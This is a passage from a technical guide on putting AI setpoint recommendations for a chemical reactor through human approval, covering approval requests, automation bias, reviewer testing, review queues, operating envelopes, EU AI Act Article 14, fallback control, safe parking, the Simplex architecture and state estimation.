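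It is better to repeat the rollout for each thermometer error consistent with the calibration records. For this reactor, the rollouts give the same result as the gate's earlier subtraction: the highest setpoint that passes is about 152 °C if the error could be up to 5 °C, and about 154 °C if it could be up to 3 °C. In both cases the worst simulated peak is 157.9 °C, which leaves only 0.1 °C for mistakes in the model. If the simulator's past peaks have been wrong by up to a degree, the setpoint should be a degree lower, at a cost of about $100 an hour.

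## Asking a person to approve a recommendation

Whether the reactor can safely run at 154 °C depends on how wrong its thermometer might be. A person has to judge that using evidence from outside the AI system, because simulation cannot determine it. The gate must therefore send the reviewer more than a proposed setpoint and an approval button.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The table shows a request sent at 10:00, in the case where the thermometer reads 5 °C low.

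| Item | Request for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Change | Raise the temperature setpoint from 150 °C to 154 °C |
| Reason | The present feed converts better at 154 °C, which is worth about $400 an hour for eight hours |
| Predicted effects | Peak reading of 154.9 °C with the change and 150.9 °C without it; no trip in either simulation |
| Data relied on | Thermometer reading of 150 °C, with its last calibration date; this morning's feed analysis |
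| Independent measurement | The heat balance on the coolant gives 155 °C, 5 °C above the thermometer |
| Deadline | 12:00 |
| If nobody answers | The setpoint stays at 150 °C and the request expires |

Without the independent measurement, everything in this request would favour approval, because the predicted effects are calculated from the same faulty reading. The software should show the two temperatures side by side and calculate the difference. At Texas City, the two flows that could have shown that the level reading was false were on separate screens.

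CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. They also suggest that operators ask for a clear explanation of how the AI system reached its output. The explanation can help operators spot a wrong assumption about the feed, but it can't show them that a reading is false.

The request should also name the operating procedure that covers the change and point out any departure from it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment in which 92 volunteers, mainly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Participants who had both on-screen procedures and AI advice tended to stop using the AI advice when the two seemed to conflict.

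The "approve" and "refuse" buttons should differ in colour, shape and position. One participant tried to close a window and pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue.

### Why silence must not count as approval

An operator who does not answer may agree with the recommendation, disagree with it, or never have seen it. In the formaldehyde experiment, several participants did not immediately notice the AI system's suggestion, and the button for acknowledging it was often overlooked. If silence counted as approval, the gate would be most likely to apply unreviewed changes during an upset, when the operator is busy with alarms.

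Acknowledging a request should not count as approval either, because it shows only that someone has seen the request. The gate should record the acknowledgement and the decision separately, with the reviewer's name and the time of each.

If the deadline passes without a decision, the setpoint stays where it is and the AI system may recalculate. A reminder halfway through is reasonable if it doesn't add another alarm to a crowded screen. The deadline should depend on how long the evidence stays valid, so a feed change at 11:00 should cancel the reactor request an hour early.

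### When the operator should pass a case on

The first reviewer will often be the board operator, who runs the unit from the control-room console. This person knows which pump is noisy and which tank is about to run out, but may have no way to check a claim about reaction chemistry. The operator should pass a case to a process engineer in any of these situations:

- The reason for the change depends on a model or a chemical effect that the operator cannot check from the console.
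- The predicted effects reach a unit that someone else runs.
- The operator has refused several similar recommendations, which suggests a fault in the AI system's model or limits.
- Two measurements disagree, and a technician has found both instruments sound.

The last of these could easily happen at the reactor. If a reference thermometer confirms the 150 °C reading, the 155 °C from the heat balance must have another cause, such as a change in how easily heat crosses the reactor wall, and finding that cause is engineering work.

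Software should start the handover when it can detect the condition itself. In one scenario of the formaldehyde experiment, participants had to call a supervisor to succeed, and some did not. Those who called were told to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of the participants attended to that alarm alone. An operator handling an upset may forget to escalate a request that only concerns extra profit. If no engineer is available at night, the request can expire.

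### What the control-room experiments found

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports on 48 participants, most of them students, at the same simulated plant. All had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had an AI adviser. The adviser used a probabilistic model of the plant to identify the fault and choose an action. A second model, trained by trial and error, then chose an exact value. For example, the first model might recommend a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second might choose 5.6.

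Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed on a tank, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup took time to start. The third was a temperature-control failure that the control room could not repair, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator worked on the repair.

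The table gives average times for 21 participants in each group. Reaction time ends at the first control action, and response time ends at the corrective adjustment. The study gives no unit for these times, but seconds would fit scenarios that lasted 15 to 18 minutes.

| Fault | Reaction time without AI | Reaction time with AI | Response time without AI | Response time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
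| Tank pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group was faster on average in every comparison. The difference in reaction time was statistically significant for the first two faults, but the difference in response time was significant only for the second. Individual times varied widely within each group.

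The results for workload are weaker than the study's abstract suggests. Participants rated their workload on six scales, and the overall score did not differ significantly between the groups. Only frustration was significantly lower with the AI adviser.

Participants with and without the AI adviser gave similar ratings of their own situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant was doing and what it would do next. But when researchers questioned them during the task, those with the adviser scored significantly lower. They may have lost some of their grasp of the plant without noticing.

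Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) appear to analyse the same experiment in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. They measured accuracy by how closely participants' actions matched the operating procedure. The AI group was more accurate overall, but its accuracy fell during the third fault, which had the most alarms. Plant outcomes, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same in both groups.

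These experiments are a limited guide to approving setpoint changes. The participants were responding to faults under time pressure, where speed helps, whereas a reviewer of the 154 °C recommendation has two hours and needs to be right. Abbas and colleagues also treated the AI system's advice as optimal, so the experiment could not show whether people notice bad advice, and catching bad advice is the main reason for asking them to review it.

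### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because no automated system has flagged it. Eye-tracking data from the formaldehyde experiment are consistent with this bias. During a critical alarm, participants with the AI adviser looked mainly at its suggestions and the control they had to adjust, and less at the written procedure. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was good. Some participants turned to the AI adviser when they had no time to follow the procedure fully. Plant operators who did the same would rely on the AI system most heavily when they had little time to check its advice.

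A high approval rate alone doesn't show automation bias. If 98% of recommendations are sound, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them. But a reviewer who approves everything without looking will also be right 98% of the time, and will miss every fault. A better test is to compare a reviewer's approval rate when the evidence supports the recommendation with the rate when it does not. The following figures are invented, with 200 requests for each reviewer.

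| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved when the two measurements agreed | 176 of 180 | 171 of 180 |
| Approved when they disagreed | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Median time when they agreed | 25 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Median time when they disagreed | 25 seconds | 9 minutes |

Reviewer A approves almost as often and just as quickly when the measurements disagree as when they agree, which suggests that A is not using the independent measurement. Someone should still ask A before drawing that conclusion, because A may know that the heat balance has been unreliable since the last shutdown, in which case the fault is in the request.

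Review times can also reveal gradual change. If the median review falls from four minutes to 30 seconds over several months, either the requests have become easier or the reviewers have stopped reading them. A supervisor can find out which by going through a few recent approvals with the people who made them.

One possible remedy is to show the reviewer the evidence before the recommendation. The reviewer first estimates the reactor's true temperature from the two measurements, then sees the proposed setpoint. This adds perhaps a minute to each review, so it makes most sense for changes with serious consequences.

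### Testing reviewers with known faults

Test cases can show how many faults reviewers miss, which approval records cannot do because nobody knows which approved recommendations were faulty. An engineer prepares a request with a deliberate fault and sends it through the usual screen, and the gate records the reviewer's decision. The software must make it impossible for a test setpoint to reach the controllers, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that the plant runs such tests, but not when, and should see the correct answer soon after each one.

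A good set of tests covers different faults, such as a heat-balance temperature 5 °C above the thermometer reading, an analysis of yesterday's feed, or a simulation run with the wrong setpoint. The set also needs sound recommendations that look unusual, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every fault by refusing everything.

A small number of tests can't measure an individual reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 faults, the estimated rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of such faults, the plant would need 59 tests without a miss, which would take about ten hours at ten minutes each. It is more practical to pool results across reviewers and look for the kinds of fault that many of them miss.

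A reviewer may also miss a fault because the request lacks the information needed to reveal it. Wan and colleagues' theorem about indistinguishable data applies to reviewers as well as to gates, so the engineer who writes a test should check that the request contains this information.

Test results probably overstate everyday performance. If one request in 20 is a test but only one real recommendation in 500 is faulty, reviewers will expect faults more often than they would without the tests. The test rate should be high enough to produce useful results, but each test takes a place in the queue.

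### How quickly a queue grows

Suppose that one reviewer handles all the held recommendations. They arrive at random, and reviews take 10 minutes on average with an exponential distribution, which means many short reviews and a few long ones. The reviewer can therefore complete six an hour. If λ recommendations arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to decision in the long run is

60 ÷ (6 − λ) minutes.

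| Holds per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Chance of taking over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 15 minutes | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 60 minutes | 37% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 120 minutes | 61% |

At six recommendations an hour, the queue keeps growing and never settles to an average length. The reviewer would keep up only if recommendations arrived at perfectly even intervals and each took the same time to review.

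Going from four holds an hour to five adds three hours of total waiting. The fifth hold takes an hour, and the other four each take 30 minutes longer.

When a reviewer is near capacity, small reductions in review time greatly shorten the wait for a decision. With five holds an hour, cutting the average review from 10 minutes to eight reduces the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to 24. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the average would be 35 minutes, because long reviews would no longer hold up the cases behind them. A second reviewer taking cases from the same queue would reduce the original 60 minutes to about 12. The time spent preparing a complete request can therefore be recovered during review, because the reviewer doesn't have to search three screens for the calibration date.

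The formula underestimates delays in a real control room. A feed change or an upset can produce several recommendations at once, which lengthens the queue even if the hourly average stays the same. The board operator also has other work. A reviewer who sees ten requests waiting may rush, and the shorter approval times can look like an improvement.

The gate can reduce the load by keeping only one open request per setpoint. When the AI system recalculates and proposes 153 °C instead of 154 °C, the new request should replace the old one.

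### Taking the queue into account

A gate that holds every recommendation above a fixed level of uncertainty ignores the state of the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a better rule for a system in which a language model answers questions and can pass them to human experts. The system should pass on a question only if

c × (1 − h) > M

where c is the cost of a wrong answer, h is the probability that the model's answer is right, and M is the marginal cost of a review. M includes the expert's time and the extra delay that this case causes for others, so it depends on how many cases are already waiting.

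Suppose a wrong answer costs $10,000. If M is $200 when the queue is empty, the system sends a person any answer with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If a backlog raises M to $1,000, the threshold rises to 10%.

Saketos and colleagues also address the case where h is unknown at first. The system gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it, so if its early estimate of the model's accuracy is too high, it stops collecting the evidence that could correct that estimate. Their method therefore uses a cautious lower estimate, which sends more cases to experts until enough results have come back. In their tests on mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could clear each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for good results when questions piled up.

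A plant should not copy this rule unchanged. The system in the study must either give the model's answer or send the question to an expert, so a long queue makes it accept riskier answers. At the reactor, the rule could let the gate raise the temperature without review because the operator was busy. But the gate can also keep the current setpoint. When the queue is long, it should therefore drop the least valuable held recommendations, without changing its standards for applying changes.

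The study also assumes that experts are always right, and it does not model anything like a faulty thermometer. Saketos and colleagues' main example of a confidence signal is agreement between several answers from the same model, but answers based on the same false reading could agree perfectly. The queue calculation is still useful for deciding which cases a person should review, as long as the gate's checks on data and limits remain in place.

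### Approving each action or approving an envelope

Instead of reviewing each action, a person can approve an operating envelope, a range of setpoints and conditions within which the AI system may act without further approval. For the reactor, an engineer might approve any setpoint from 150 °C to 152 °C, provided that the thermometer's calibration is valid and the temperature calculated from the heat balance stays within an agreed margin of the thermometer reading.

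Approving each action lets an operator take account of things that nobody put into the rules. The operator may know that a contractor is working near the reactor or that the laboratory has just questioned a sample. Individual approval also keeps operators in practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

But individual approval becomes a formality if there are too many requests. The setpoints for Luo and colleagues' chillers changed every five minutes. If each review took 10 minutes, two people would have to work without a break to approve every change, and they could not keep up if anything irregular happened. They would probably either fall behind or start approving changes without reading them.

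Supporters of an envelope can argue that it puts human attention where it is most useful. An engineer can spend a day examining the thermometer, the limits and the downstream equipment, which an operator does not have time to do for a single change of 1 °C. Software can then enforce the resulting envelope every time.

The main objection is that one mistake in the envelope affects every action inside it. If the engineer relied on an incorrect calibration record, the AI system could run the reactor too hot for weeks without sending anyone an approval request. A series of permitted changes can also do harm, as it did in Alhazmi's three trips.

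Expiry conditions partly address this objection. The reactor's envelope could lapse when the feed changes, when the calibration expires, or when the heat balance estimate differs too much from the thermometer reading. A daily summary would let the engineer review the changes as a sequence. Neither measure would reveal an error shared by the thermometer and the heat balance, but neither would reviewing each action.

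For most plants, it is sensible to use an envelope for small, frequent, reversible changes and require individual approval for everything else. A person should also decide whether to widen the envelope, based on operating results.

### Official guidance on human oversight

CISA and ASD's ACSC published joint guidance in December 2025 with agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. A language model might suggest a more profitable temperature for the reactor, but it should not decide whether the thermometer is accurate enough.

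The agencies suggest putting an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process, so that a new setpoint gets the same scrutiny as one proposed by an engineer. If the AI updates control logic directly, they recommend requiring a person to step in at points triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or a change in the plant's state. An envelope with expiry conditions fits this advice fairly well.

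Under the guidance, plants should also log the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. An investigator can then tell whether the AI system or an operator wrote 154 °C. Operators should know how often the AI system raises false alarms and misses real problems.

All of this is voluntary, and it leaves the plant to decide which changes need approval and how many one person can review.

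### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

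The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 14 unchanged but postponed its application, so the article does not yet apply to any plant. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems connected with products covered by Annex I.

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) sets out these two routes to high-risk status:

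- Annex III includes AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A power station could fall under this heading, but an ordinary chemical plant or office cooling system generally would not. The Act also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm.
- Annex I covers regulated products, such as pressure equipment. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of such a product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by a third party.

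For setpoint recommendations, most cases will depend on whether the AI system counts as a "safety component". The amended Act excludes AI systems used solely for performance optimization, automation and similar purposes unrelated to safety. An introductory recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal title of the same law, explains that a safety function depends on the purpose the provider intends. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, for critical infrastructure, the European Commission's draft guidelines similarly exclude functions that only inform or optimize.

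However, the amended Act also makes an AI system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is optimization. The reactor's AI system is meant to earn an extra $400 an hour, but a bad recommendation could take the reactor past its operating limit. Whether that would endanger anyone depends on what happens above 158 °C and how reliably the separate trip works. A company should therefore assess the consequences of failure before it relies on the exclusion.

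According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, AI in machinery will mostly fall under the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Article 14 of the AI Act will therefore apply to those systems indirectly.

Companies that want to prepare have few official standards to work from. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

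An AI system already in service before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A plant that installs a setpoint optimizer in 2026 may therefore never have to meet Article 14 for that version, even if the system is high-risk. A later redesign that lets the optimizer apply changes instead of only recommending them could bring it under the article.

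## Running the plant while a recommendation is held

The reviewer has until 12:00 to decide on the 154 °C request, and the reactor must keep running in the meantime. During a hold or after a refusal, the plant relies on a fallback, which can be a controller, an estimator that replaces a doubtful reading, or an operating state such as a lower temperature.

### Five ways to run the plant during a hold

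| Choice | When it is right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current setpoint | The plant is steady, and the setpoint is safe for every instrument error the evidence allows | The plant may be heading for trouble anyway |
| Return to conventional advanced control | The AI system normally moves the setpoints every few minutes, and the older controller still works | It usually reads the same instruments |
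| Make a small, reversible part of the move | That part is safe even if the doubt proves justified | It cannot reveal a constant instrument error |
| Go to a safe intermediate state ("safe parking") | Nobody can show that the current setpoint is safe, but a less demanding state is | The plant may be unable to return to normal |
| Shut down | No safe running state is left, or the fallback has run out of time | Lost production and the hazards of restarting |

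On an ordinary day, the reactor should stay at 150 °C. This costs $400 an hour in lost gain but requires no adjustments.

Freezing setpoints is a poorer choice where the AI system normally changes them constantly. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, a two-hour freeze would leave the chillers on setpoints chosen for earlier weather, so returning to the buildings' ordinary rules makes more sense. Conventional control can also be a strong fallback in a chemical plant, since it had no trips in Alhazmi's Tennessee Eastman tests. But a controller unused for two years may contain a model of a pump that has since been replaced, so engineers should run the plant on it from time to time to check that it still works.

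A partial move to 152 °C, which the gate can already certify, cuts the loss from a two-hour hold from $800 to $400. It also tests the AI system's prediction, because if conversion barely improves at 152 °C, there is less reason to go to 154 °C. Partial moves don't suit changes that must be made together, such as a higher temperature that is safe only with a lower feed rate.

### When keeping the current setpoint is dangerous

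A plant can change a great deal while its setpoints stay the same. In 18 of the 20 fault scenarios that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, the plant stopped if nobody intervened. For example, the pressure at the top of their distillation column rises whenever more vapour arrives than the condenser can turn back into liquid. If the condenser loses cooling, vapour keeps arriving and the pressure climbs towards a trip.

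Other cases are less dramatic:

- A new feed may react faster than the one for which the operator chose 150 °C.
- During a start-up, the current setpoint may be a step on the way to somewhere else, where nobody meant the plant to stay.
- The evidence may allow such a large instrument error that the current setpoint is no longer certifiably safe. For the reactor, a possible error of 8 °C is enough.

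The gate should therefore check whether the plant can safely stay at the current setpoint before it starts a hold. The shadow rollout already includes a run without the change, and if that run crosses a limit, waiting is not a safe default. The run also determines the reviewer's deadline. If the plant would trip in 40 minutes and a feed cut takes 10 minutes to work, the reviewer has at most 30 minutes, and the approval request should show that deadline instead of the usual two hours.

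### Safe parking

A plant that can neither stay where it is nor go where the AI system suggests may still be able to run somewhere else. Gandhi and Mhaskar (2008), in *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems*, worked out how to choose such a state when a valve or heater fails and the plant has to wait for its repair. A safe-park point has to meet two conditions:

1. The equipment that still works can bring the plant to that point from its present state.
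2. The normal controller can bring the plant back from there after the repair.

The need to park a plant where it can return to normal operation is easy to overlook. Gandhi and Mhaskar simulated a heating valve failing shut on an exothermic reactor that normally runs at about 120 °C. When they parked the reactor at about 123 °C with a reactant concentration of 1.05 kmol/m³, the normal controller could not return it to its usual state after the repair. When they parked it at 120 °C and 0.93 kmol/m³, the controller could. The two points look equally harmless on a screen, and distinguishing them requires calculating the states from which the normal controller can recover. Gandhi and Mhaskar also warn that leaving the working equipment at its usual settings during a fault can bring a plant to a state from which it cannot return to normal operation.

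If several points meet both conditions, Gandhi and Mhaskar compare the cost of moving to each one, staying there and returning, and give more weight to staying if the repair will be slow. In their example, a third point had a simulated cost of 1,105 on the study's scale, compared with 4,072 for the 120 °C point.

Parking one unit can affect its neighbours. Gandhi and Mhaskar, in *A Safe-parking framework for plant-wide fault-tolerant control*, distinguish faults whose effects stay within one unit from those that require action downstream. *Safe-Parking of Networked Process Systems with Recycle Streams* describes a case where no parking point for one reactor would let the other units run normally, so the whole plant had to be parked together.

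The original method assumes that the controller knows the plant's full state. *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems: Handling Uncertainty and Lack of Measurements* points out that limited measurements and disturbances can invalidate the method's guarantees. This is a serious limitation when the plant is parked because a thermometer may be wrong, so the parking point needs extra margin. If the invented reactor parked at 145 °C, its true temperature would stay at or below 154 °C even with an 8 °C measurement error and a 1 °C swing. At $100 an hour per degree, parking there instead of running at 150 °C would cost about $500 an hour. The operator should reduce the feed before lowering the temperature, to keep unreacted material from building up.

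Shutting down is right when no parking point exists. Vyas and Mercangöz's cooling-loss scenarios may be an example, because no single permitted action could fix them. If so, an early, orderly shutdown would be better than waiting for the trip. But shutting down also carries risk, because the plant has to start again, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart.

### The Simplex architecture

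Handing the plant to a simpler controller helps only if that controller can still keep it safe. The Simplex architecture arranges two controllers so that the handover always happens in time.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) tells of a research department that found better setpoints and a better processing sequence and proved them on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted them because the last attempt to change its control code had stopped production. Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote would not have helped. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old version outvotes the new one. If they upgrade a majority, the system uses the new version's output even when a bug has made it wrong.

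Simplex uses two different controllers instead of identical copies. One is capable but unverified, such as an AI system. The other is simpler, and engineers have verified its behavior. A decision module monitors the plant and selects which controller runs it.

The decision module needs to know the simpler controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which that controller is guaranteed to stabilize the plant. Engineers remove any states that break a safety limit, and what remains is the safe region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, give the rule for a delivery robot. The AI controller stays in charge only if

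x′ ∈ S and t ≥ t_s + T_d

where x′ is the state predicted one control step ahead, S is the safe region, t is the present time, t_s is the time of the last switch to the simpler controller, and T_d is the minimum time that controller must then stay in charge. Otherwise, the simpler controller takes over.

Suppose a fault makes the reactor's temperature rise by 0.5 °C a minute, and the simpler controller needs four minutes to stop the rise. The temperature will go up another 2 °C after the switch, so the switch has to happen by 156 °C to keep the reactor within its 158 °C limit. If the decision module checks once a minute, it has to switch by 155.5 °C, because the temperature can rise 0.5 °C between checks. Switching at 158 °C would let the temperature reach 160 °C.

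The AI controller doesn't have to be right under this arrangement. Sha's principle, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, is to reject any command that might make the plant unstable and give the rest the benefit of the doubt. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, by then in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the older laws can handle. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, applied the architecture to an industrial process that deposits thin films from a plasma.

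*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shielding, which blocks or modifies one action and leaves the AI system in charge, from switching, which hands control to another controller. A gate that holds the 154 °C recommendation shields the reactor. If the AI system's assumptions fail more generally, for example because half the instruments have lost power, the plant should switch to the other controller.

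The hard part is working out the safe region. If engineers make it too large, the switch comes too late, and if they make it too small, the plant keeps falling back unnecessarily and loses the benefit of the AI system. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this loss in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* by preparing several verified controllers and choosing among them as conditions change. On their robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so computing time should not be an obstacle in a plant that responds over minutes.

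The simpler controller is often difficult to verify too, because in many plants the natural fallback is model predictive control, whose behaviour is hard to prove in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. This makes more controllers eligible, but the checks must finish in time on every step.

### Switching back without a jump

If the AI controller took over again as soon as the reactor fell to 155.4 °C, control could switch between the two controllers every few minutes. This would wear the cooling valve, and rapid switching can make a plant unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. The minimum time T_d prevents this. A simple loop needs about four time constants to settle, so T_d should be at least 20 minutes for a reactor loop with a five-minute time constant. A lower threshold for returning control to the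 AI, such as 153 °C, gives further protection.

Waiting doesn't fix the problem that made the operator take control from the AI system. If the problem was a doubtful thermometer, the system should stay out of control of the plant until the technician has finished with the thermometer, even if the reactor looks steady. The system should then calculate a new recommendation, since the old one was for earlier conditions.

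The handover can also disturb the plant. A standby controller with integral action keeps adding up the difference between the reading and its own setpoint, even though its output doesn't move the valve. If the cooling valve is 40% open and the standby controller's output has drifted to 65%, switching directly to that controller would suddenly open the valve by 25 percentage points and chill the reactor.

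Bumpless transfer is the standard remedy. The controller's output is u = K × e + I, where e is the reading minus the setpoint, K is the gain and I is the accumulated integral term. At the moment of transfer, the software sets

I = u₀ − K × e

where u₀ is the present valve position. With a gain of 5% per degree and a reading 1 °C above the setpoint, I becomes 40 − 5 = 35%, so the new controller starts at exactly 40%. If its setpoint is different, the software can start from the present reading and move gradually to the new value. The same calculation works in the other direction when the AI system returns.

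When the reactor is close to its limit, the software should skip the bumpless calculation and apply the cooling set by the simpler controller. The reason for switching is then to add cooling suddenly, which a smooth start would prevent.

Engineers can also blend the two outputs, gradually giving more weight to the simpler controller as the plant nears a limit. Jäger and colleagues explain that blending moves the valve more smoothly than a hard switch but is harder to prove safe, because two sensible commands can cancel out.

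### Replacing a doubtful estimate

Even the simplest controller needs a temperature value. When the technician removes the thermometer for testing, software has to estimate the reactor temperature from other data. The same problem arises when a soft sensor for purity becomes unreliable.

| Estimator | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | A model of how the plant changes, the size of the model and instrument errors, and at least one sound measurement | Reports too much confidence if those error sizes are wrong, and follows a biased instrument |
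| Moving-horizon estimation | The same, plus known physical limits and enough computing time | May not finish in time, and can mistake a constant bias for a real change |
| Linear regression soft sensor | Past records with accurate values of the target, over a wide range of conditions | Extrapolates badly, and reproduces any bias in the records |
| Balance model | Flows, temperatures and physical constants | Goes wrong when a constant changes, as when deposits form on the reactor wall |
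| Correction from laboratory samples | Regular samples with accurate sampling times | Results arrive late and may belong to an earlier feed |

A Kalman filter alternates between two steps. The predict step moves the estimate forward with the model:

x̂⁻ = Ax̂ + Bu and P⁻ = APAᵀ + Q

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u is the control input, A and B describe how the plant responds, P is the variance of the estimate, and Q is the variance that each step of prediction adds. When a reading y arrives, the update step corrects the prediction:

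K = P⁻Cᵀ ÷ (CP⁻Cᵀ + R), x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(y − Cx̂⁻) and P = (I − KC)P⁻

C converts the state into an expected reading, R is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. K is now the filter's gain, which determines how far the estimate moves towards the reading.

Suppose the thermometer is out of use, and the filter's estimate starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, or a variance of 0.25 °C². Each minute of prediction adds 0.1 °C² to the variance, so after 30 minutes the variance is 3.25 °C² and the standard deviation is 1.8 °C. A heat balance then gives 155 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C (a variance of 2.25 °C²), while the model still predicts 150 °C. The gain is 3.25 ÷ (3.25 + 2.25) = 0.59, so the estimate moves to about 153 °C and its standard deviation falls to 1.15 °C.

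The 153 °C estimate is a compromise between two conflicting sources. If the heat balance is right, the estimate is still 2 °C too low. More heat-balance results will bring it closer, but they will also make the filter understate the uncertainty, because it treats the heat balance's constant 1.2 °C error as random. With an update every minute, the reported standard deviation would settle at about 0.65 °C, while the real one would be about 1.3 °C.

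Moving-horizon estimation looks at a recent window, such as the last hour, and finds the history that best fits both the model and the readings. In its usual form, the software minimizes

(x₀ − x̄₀)² ÷ P₀ + Σ wₖ² ÷ Q + Σ vₖ² ÷ R

where x₀ is the state at the start of the window, x̄₀ is the earlier estimate of that state with variance P₀, wₖ is the amount by which the plant departs from the model at step k, and vₖ is the difference between a reading and the true value. The software can rule out impossible histories, such as a negative concentration. It can also insert a late laboratory result at the time someone took the sample, if the window reaches back that far.

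A linear regression soft sensor is much simpler. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so an engineer can check it by hand. For the reactor, it might estimate temperature from the outlet temperature, the coolant's temperature rise and the feed rate. But if engineers fitted the coefficients while the thermometer was reading 5 °C low, the estimate will also be 5 °C low.

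When the software uses a laboratory result to correct its estimate, it must compare the result with the estimate from when the sample was taken, not when the result arrived. Suppose a soft sensor estimated 96% purity at 08:00, and at 14:00 the laboratory reports 95% for the 08:00 sample. The software might lower its present estimate by half a percentage point, which is only half the difference, because the laboratory also makes errors.

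Zong and colleagues used a more elaborate version, in which each late result updates five possible causes of error through a Kalman step. The corrections start afresh after a change such as maintenance or a new operating condition, which limits the carry-over from an earlier feed. In their tests on the mine-waste tank with the change hidden from the inputs, one model's average error was 22.96 without corrections. Late measurements alone reduced it to 20.46, adding process signals reduced it to 18.47, and adding a language model's reading of the plant logs reduced it to 18.33. A plant could therefore leave the language model out of its fallback estimator and keep nearly all of the benefit.

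A learned model can also forecast the missing readings. In *Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks*, Tomasetto, Braghin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this so that a controller could keep working through sensor failures and delays in simulated systems. A forecast can cover a short gap, but it contains no new information about the plant, so it becomes less reliable the longer the gap lasts.

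### How long the reactor can run without its thermometer

The thermometer and the heat balance disagree by 5 °C, so the technician may distrust both. If the thermometer is removed and nobody uses the heat balance, the fallback can only predict. The calculation below shows how long it can do this, with the same starting uncertainty and growth as before.

After t minutes, the variance is σ₀² + qt, where σ₀ is the initial standard deviation of 0.5 °C and q is 0.1 °C² a minute. Engineers might require three standard deviations to stay within the margin m between the estimated temperature and the limit:

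3 × √(σ₀² + qt) ≤ m

Solving for t gives the expiry time:

t = ((m ÷ 3)² − σ₀²) ÷ q

After 30 minutes, three standard deviations come to 3 × √3.25 = 5.4 °C. They reach the 8 °C margin after (7.11 − 0.25) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 69 minutes. A laboratory result that takes six hours would arrive far too late to help.

A real expiry time should be much shorter than 69 minutes. The 8 °C margin assumes the reactor is at 150 °C when the thermometer comes out, but that figure comes from the thermometer the technician is testing. The temperature also swings by up to 1 °C. The table subtracts allowances for thermometer error and this swing from the margin.

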